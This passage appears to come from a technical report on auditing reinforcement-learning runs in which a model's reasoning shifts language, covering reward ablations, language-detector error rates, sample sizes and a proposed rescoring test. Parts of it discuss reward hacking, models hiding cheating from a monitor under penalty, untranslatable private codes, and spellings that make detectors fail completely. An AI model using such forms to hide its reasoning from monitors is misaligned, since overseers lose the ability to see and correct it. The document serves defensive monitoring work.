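| Random reward | 98.06% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 98.22% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| The same, with language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| The same, with language and obedience | 98.27% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

All three real rewards nearly eliminated the two formatting faults, while the random reward didn't change either much, which is good evidence that the content of the reward caused the improvement. The accuracy gains of about 3 points are smaller than the 7.7-point difference that changing the random seed had made earlier, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not count them.

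The language reward brought no visible benefit. A policy that reasons in the right language 98 per cent of the time will do so in all eight responses to about 85 per cent of prompts, and a bonus that all eight receive cancels out. The run was also so short that there was almost no language drift to prevent. The result doesn't contradict the Ukrainian experiment, where the reward stopped the language from disappearing.

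Compliance with the instruction to reason in English rose by 9 points, short of the 15-point rise and 60 per cent compliance that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had required before calling the behaviour trainable. It rose by 4 points even in the version with no reward for language or obedience, but by only 1 point in the version with the language reward. That reward favoured the instructed language whenever a prompt specified one. Most prompts did not, and for those it favoured the language of the question, which may have strengthened the habit that the instruction was meant to override. Each version was run only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

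The attacks covered only exploits that the developers had thought of, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos saved every response from training with its score on each part of the reward. This let them trace a suspicious rise in any score to the responses that produced it.

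## Checking a training run and deciding what a language shift means

Saved responses help only if someone summarises them in time to stop the run. At regular checkpoints, the developer can sample outputs for a fixed set of prompts that training doesn't use and compare them with the starting model's. The set should include prompts in languages missing from the training data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a reward covering only Indic languages taught a model to answer English prompts in Indic scripts. The developers fixed this by including 1,509 English prompts, 9.9 per cent of the training input.

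The set should also separate prompts that name a language from prompts that only imply one. The share of that model's answers in the right script rose from 38.4 to 90.5 per cent when the prompt asked for Hindi, but stayed near zero when the prompt only implied it. An average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden this failure.

### What to record

| Record at each checkpoint | What a change can mean | Basis |
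|---|---|---|
| Share of each language and script in the answers | The model is ignoring the requested language | Published practice |
| The same shares in the reasoning | The model has switched where users may not look | Published practice |
| Average reward for each language, compared within a prompt | Training will make the higher-scoring language more common | Published for mixed against single-language text |
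| Share of all reward that goes to wrong answers | The model is earning a language bonus without solving the task | Published practice |
| Share of text that the detector can't classify | The model is using a form that nobody has tested | Proposal |

The language of the reasoning and the language of the answer need to be measured separately because models often return to the prompt's language for the answer. The reward in *R3S* (2026) requires both the reasoning and the answer to pass a language detector. Li and colleagues tracked scores separately for mixed-language and single-language responses, and attribute the spread of mixing to mixed responses scoring higher.

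*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) gives an example of the fourth record, which it calls a reward ledger. In the first phase of training, the model could earn credit for its language even when its answer was wrong. Wrong answers received 44 to 82 per cent of all reward, so the second phase stopped giving them credit for language.

On hard problems, even a small reward for wrong answers can make up much of the total. R3S gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, provided that the response passes its checks on language, format and repetition. If 100 responses all pass and 10 are correct, the correct answers receive 10 points and the wrong ones 9, or 47 per cent of the total reward. GRPO cancels any reward that every response in a group receives, so this isn't necessarily harmful. The warning sign is that reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

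### Line-level and word-level measures

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) defined two measures that later work has adapted. The *line-level pass rate* is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The paper identifies languages with fastText and checks only lines of more than four words, because fastText is less precise on shorter ones. Among responses that pass this test, the *word-level pass rate* is the share with no stray words from another language.

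Language detectors were too unreliable on single words, so the word-level test uses simple rules. For languages written in non-Latin scripts, it checks for English dictionary words. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, it checks for characters from other scripts, so a German response with French words in it would pass.

The two rates can also be combined into one:

combined rate = 2 × L × W / (L + W)

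where L is the line-level rate and W the word-level rate. If only 1 in 100 responses to Arabic prompts is in Arabic, and that one has no stray words, L is 1 per cent and W is 100 per cent. The combined rate is 2 per cent, which reflects the failure much better than W does.

Later papers use similar names for different quantities. In *TLPO* (2026), the "word pass rate" is a share of words, while the rate that Marchisio and colleagues defined is a share of responses. If every Korean response has 200 words and one of them is English, TLPO's rate is 99.5 per cent and Marchisio and colleagues' rate is zero. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses instead of relying on a single level.

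A developer can also count the responses that contain any character from an unintended script. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on a translation test and reported stray Latin characters in 0.67 per cent of GPT-5-Chat's responses and 5.07 per cent of those from a large Qwen3 model. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate is zero at the start of a training run.

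All-or-nothing measures become stricter as responses get longer. Marchisio and colleagues limited responses to 100 tokens and removed prompts that called for code or equations, but a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and contain a lot of code and equations. If a detector wrongly flags one line in 1,000, a 100-line chain of thought will fail about 10 per cent of the time and a 1,000-line one 63 per cent. Since reinforcement learning often lengthens reasoning, the pass rate could fall without any change in language. Removing formulas and code and then calculating the share of lines in each language avoids this problem.

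### How often detectors are wrong

GlotLID (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023), the language detector in the WALAR translation reward, estimates a probability for each language from the short letter sequences in a text. It can also return "undetermined" when no language reaches a chosen probability. Counting these results gives the share of text it cannot classify.

On clean sentences in 196 languages, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 cut the average false-positive rate from 0.42 to 0.13 per cent. But it also lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls as missed cases and false alarms increase, from 0.917 to 0.887. Some ordinary text will always be unclassifiable, so the developer should look for a rise in the unclassifiable share above the starting model's level.

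Language identification is less accurate on messier text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, many of them poorly served by existing tools. For the languages it covers, GlotLID had an F1 of 0.69 on this text, compared with 0.97 on a set of clean translated sentences. The two sets contain different languages, so text quality may not explain the whole difference.

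Identifying the language of short text is even harder. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID gave the right language an average probability of 0.98 for a sentence but 0.31 for a single word. The model labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, trained a new detector and fastText on the same data, then tested both on short, noisy text in 201 languages. The new detector had an F1 of 0.42 and fastText 0.16, so even the better one was often wrong.

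MaskLID (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) detects the main language of a mixed text, removes the words most strongly associated with it, and repeats the process on what is left. It found both languages in 91 of 333 Turkish–English sentences, compared with 4 for GlotLID alone, but in only 22 of 712 Nepali–English sentences. It generally misses a single borrowed word.

In Radoła and colleagues' larger test, MaskLID with GlotLID identified exactly the right languages in 30 per cent of mixed sentences and 76 per cent of single-language ones. WALAR used the same pair of tools, so its language check may have missed some mixing. Radoła and colleagues' improved method got 54 and 88 per cent right. It took about 25 seconds to process 80 short sentences on a desktop computer, so it is better suited to checking samples than every output of a training run.

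Language detectors can fail completely on unusual spelling. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four detectors on text that a program had altered. GlotLID and two others had an F1 of zero on Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian written in Latin letters. All four scored zero on Kazakh written in Arabic letters. When the program put a space between every letter of English text, three scored zero and fastText scored 0.12. Replacing letters with numbers lowered the scores much less.

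The detectors in that test always had to name a language, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold would have marked the altered text as undetermined. A developer can also run checks that need little compute and no detector, such as measuring average word length, which falls to one character in letter-spaced text. Detecting ordinary words used with private meanings requires the partial-trace tests with outside readers.

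### How many outputs to sample

If a form appears in 1 per cent of outputs, the chance that n random outputs all lack it is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

which means 299 outputs. For a form in 0.1 per cent of outputs, the number is 2,995.

These figures assume independent outputs and a perfect detector. Outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the 299 outputs should come from 299 different prompts. If the detector flags only 30 per cent of the outputs that contain the form, the effective rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and the developer needs 998 outputs.

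False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose a form appears in 0.1 per cent of outputs, and the detector never misses it but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 outputs:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the form | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs without it | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,099 |

Only 100 of the 1,099 alarms are right, or about one in 11. If the detector caught only 30 of those 100 cases, about one alarm in 34 would be right.

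A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is not a pessimistic assumption when the developer is looking for any unexpected language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured GlotLID's average false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent per language across 76 widely supported languages. Added up over all 76, that means roughly 8 per cent of texts get a wrong label, although the rate should be lower for major languages.

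A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Another detector that also never misses the form and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would leave about 10 of the 999 false alarms, and 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Detectors trained on similar text will probably make the same mistakes, so a fluent speaker is a better second check.

The developer can also compare the flagged share with the starting model's. In the example, the share would rise from 1.1 to about 2.0 per cent if the form spread from 0.1 to 1 per cent of outputs. With 3,000 outputs from each model, that rise is nearly three times its standard error. The comparison assumes a stable false-alarm rate, so an increase in formulas or code could cause the same rise.

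### The rescoring test

When reward and the use of a new language rise together, the developer needs to know whether the text improved or only changed form. The rescoring test compares the reward gain before and after translating the text. The test is a proposal based on reasoning, though researchers have tested several of its parts separately.

Suppose average reward rose by 0.60 while a model moved from English to Kazakh, and the evaluator handles English well. The developer takes 200 prompts and, for each, one output from before the shift and one from after it. The developer translates the Kazakh outputs into English, and the English outputs into Kazakh and back so that both sets have been through a translator, then scores the originals and the translations.

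| Version scored | Before the shift | After the shift | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| Translated | 2.05 | 2.20 | 0.15 |

The gain shrinks from 0.60 to 0.15, so 0.45 of it, or three-quarters, came with the change of form. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, its 95 per cent interval is 0.24 to 0.66. In that case, there is good evidence that form has an effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

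Translation can mislead in three ways. If the translator repairs mistakes in the Kazakh, the translated score is too high and the test understates the effect of form. If the translator loses content, the test overstates the effect. The evaluator may also prefer the style of translated text. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between human text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o favoured the machine version most in languages with little data.

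Translating the English outputs into another language and back controls for style. In the table, this raised their average score from 2.00 to 2.05. A large change would mean that translation affects scores too much for the test to be useful. The developer can reuse the planted flaws from the coverage audit to check whether translation repairs or loses content.

Published evidence on content lost in translation is mildly reassuring for languages with plenty of data. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of original responses with its ratings of their English translations. The distributions of ratings were similar for most languages but differed somewhat for Zulu. Even where the distributions were similar, the judge may have rated individual responses differently from their translations.

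To check individual items, *M-GATE* (2026) had three small models judge whether English sentences kept their meaning after translation into another language and back. The models' average rating correlated at 0.78 with that of professional annotators, which seems high enough to help remove the worst translations.

The language of the rubric can also affect scores. In informal checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish ones under an English rubric, and that translating the rubric into Spanish raised the Spanish scores. If the evaluator uses a rubric, repeating the test with a translated one can show whether the rubric needs fixing.

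The test doesn't help with an answer checker, which ignores the reasoning, or with a private code that nobody can translate.

### Deciding what to do

The four causes described earlier call for different responses. To tell the causes apart, the developer can restart training from a checkpoint before the shift and run short *branches*, each with one change.

| Cause | Test | Expected result | Response | Basis |
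|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator overrates the form | Rescore translated outputs and have fluent speakers judge a sample | Most of the gain disappears, and the speakers see little improvement | Repair the evaluator and resume from before the shift | Score gaps are published; the rescoring test is a proposal |
| Form helps solve the task | Hold one branch to the old form | Task success falls | Accept the switch if a competent reader can follow the new form; otherwise add a constraint | The test is published; the rule for accepting is a proposal |
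| Nothing scores the form | Repeat the run with new random seeds, and hold one branch to the old form | The direction varies, and holding the form costs little | Add a language constraint | Constraints are published; repeating runs for this purpose is a proposal |
| Form hides something | Decode outputs and look for cheating; run one branch without the monitor's penalty | Readers find cheating, and the shift slows without the penalty | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, and fix the loophole and the penalty | Hiding under monitor pressure is published; this test for a language shift is a proposal |

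If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the developer should check for hidden cheating first, because translation can also lower the score by exposing cheating. A "competent reader" is a person or monitor that has passed an audit in the new language, including tests with planted misbehaviour. A developer can accept a language switch in the reasoning without accepting one in the answer, which the user has to read.

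If a model's task success falls when it is forced back into English, that doesn't prove the new language is better for reasoning. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model whose fine-tuning had linked English reasoning with refusing one kind of question. When the experimenters rewarded correct answers to those questions, with no reward for language, the model moved towards Chinese reasoning, even on other questions. Forcing such a model back into English would probably bring back the refusals and lower its success, so the developer should read the failed responses before concluding that Chinese helps.

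Repeated runs can drift towards the same language by chance. If each run were equally likely to drift towards either of two languages, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time, while six would agree only about 3 per cent of the time. Full runs are expensive, so short branches from the point where the shift began are more practical. Runs can also agree because of a tendency in the starting model.

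When a language shift calls for a constraint, the size of the penalty matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gave a response the lowest score in the batch minus 10 if the prompt was in English and the response's reasoning or final text contained non-English tokens.

Under standard GRPO, a penalty this large can weaken the rest of the training signal. Suppose a group has seven English responses that score from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. The worst has an advantage of −1.5 and the best 1.5. If an eighth response mixes languages and receives −10, its advantage is −2.6, but the worst English response now has an advantage of about 0 and the best 0.75. The update discourages mixing but hardly discourages low-scoring English responses. A smaller penalty would preserve more of the difference between good and bad English responses, but it still has to outweigh what the model gains by switching.

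A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint only if they have kept one from before the shift. The developers of the Indic model saved a checkpoint every 5 steps in a 40-step run. The best checkpoint to restart from may be from well before the first alarm, because a form can spread for some time before a sample of 299 outputs is likely to include it.
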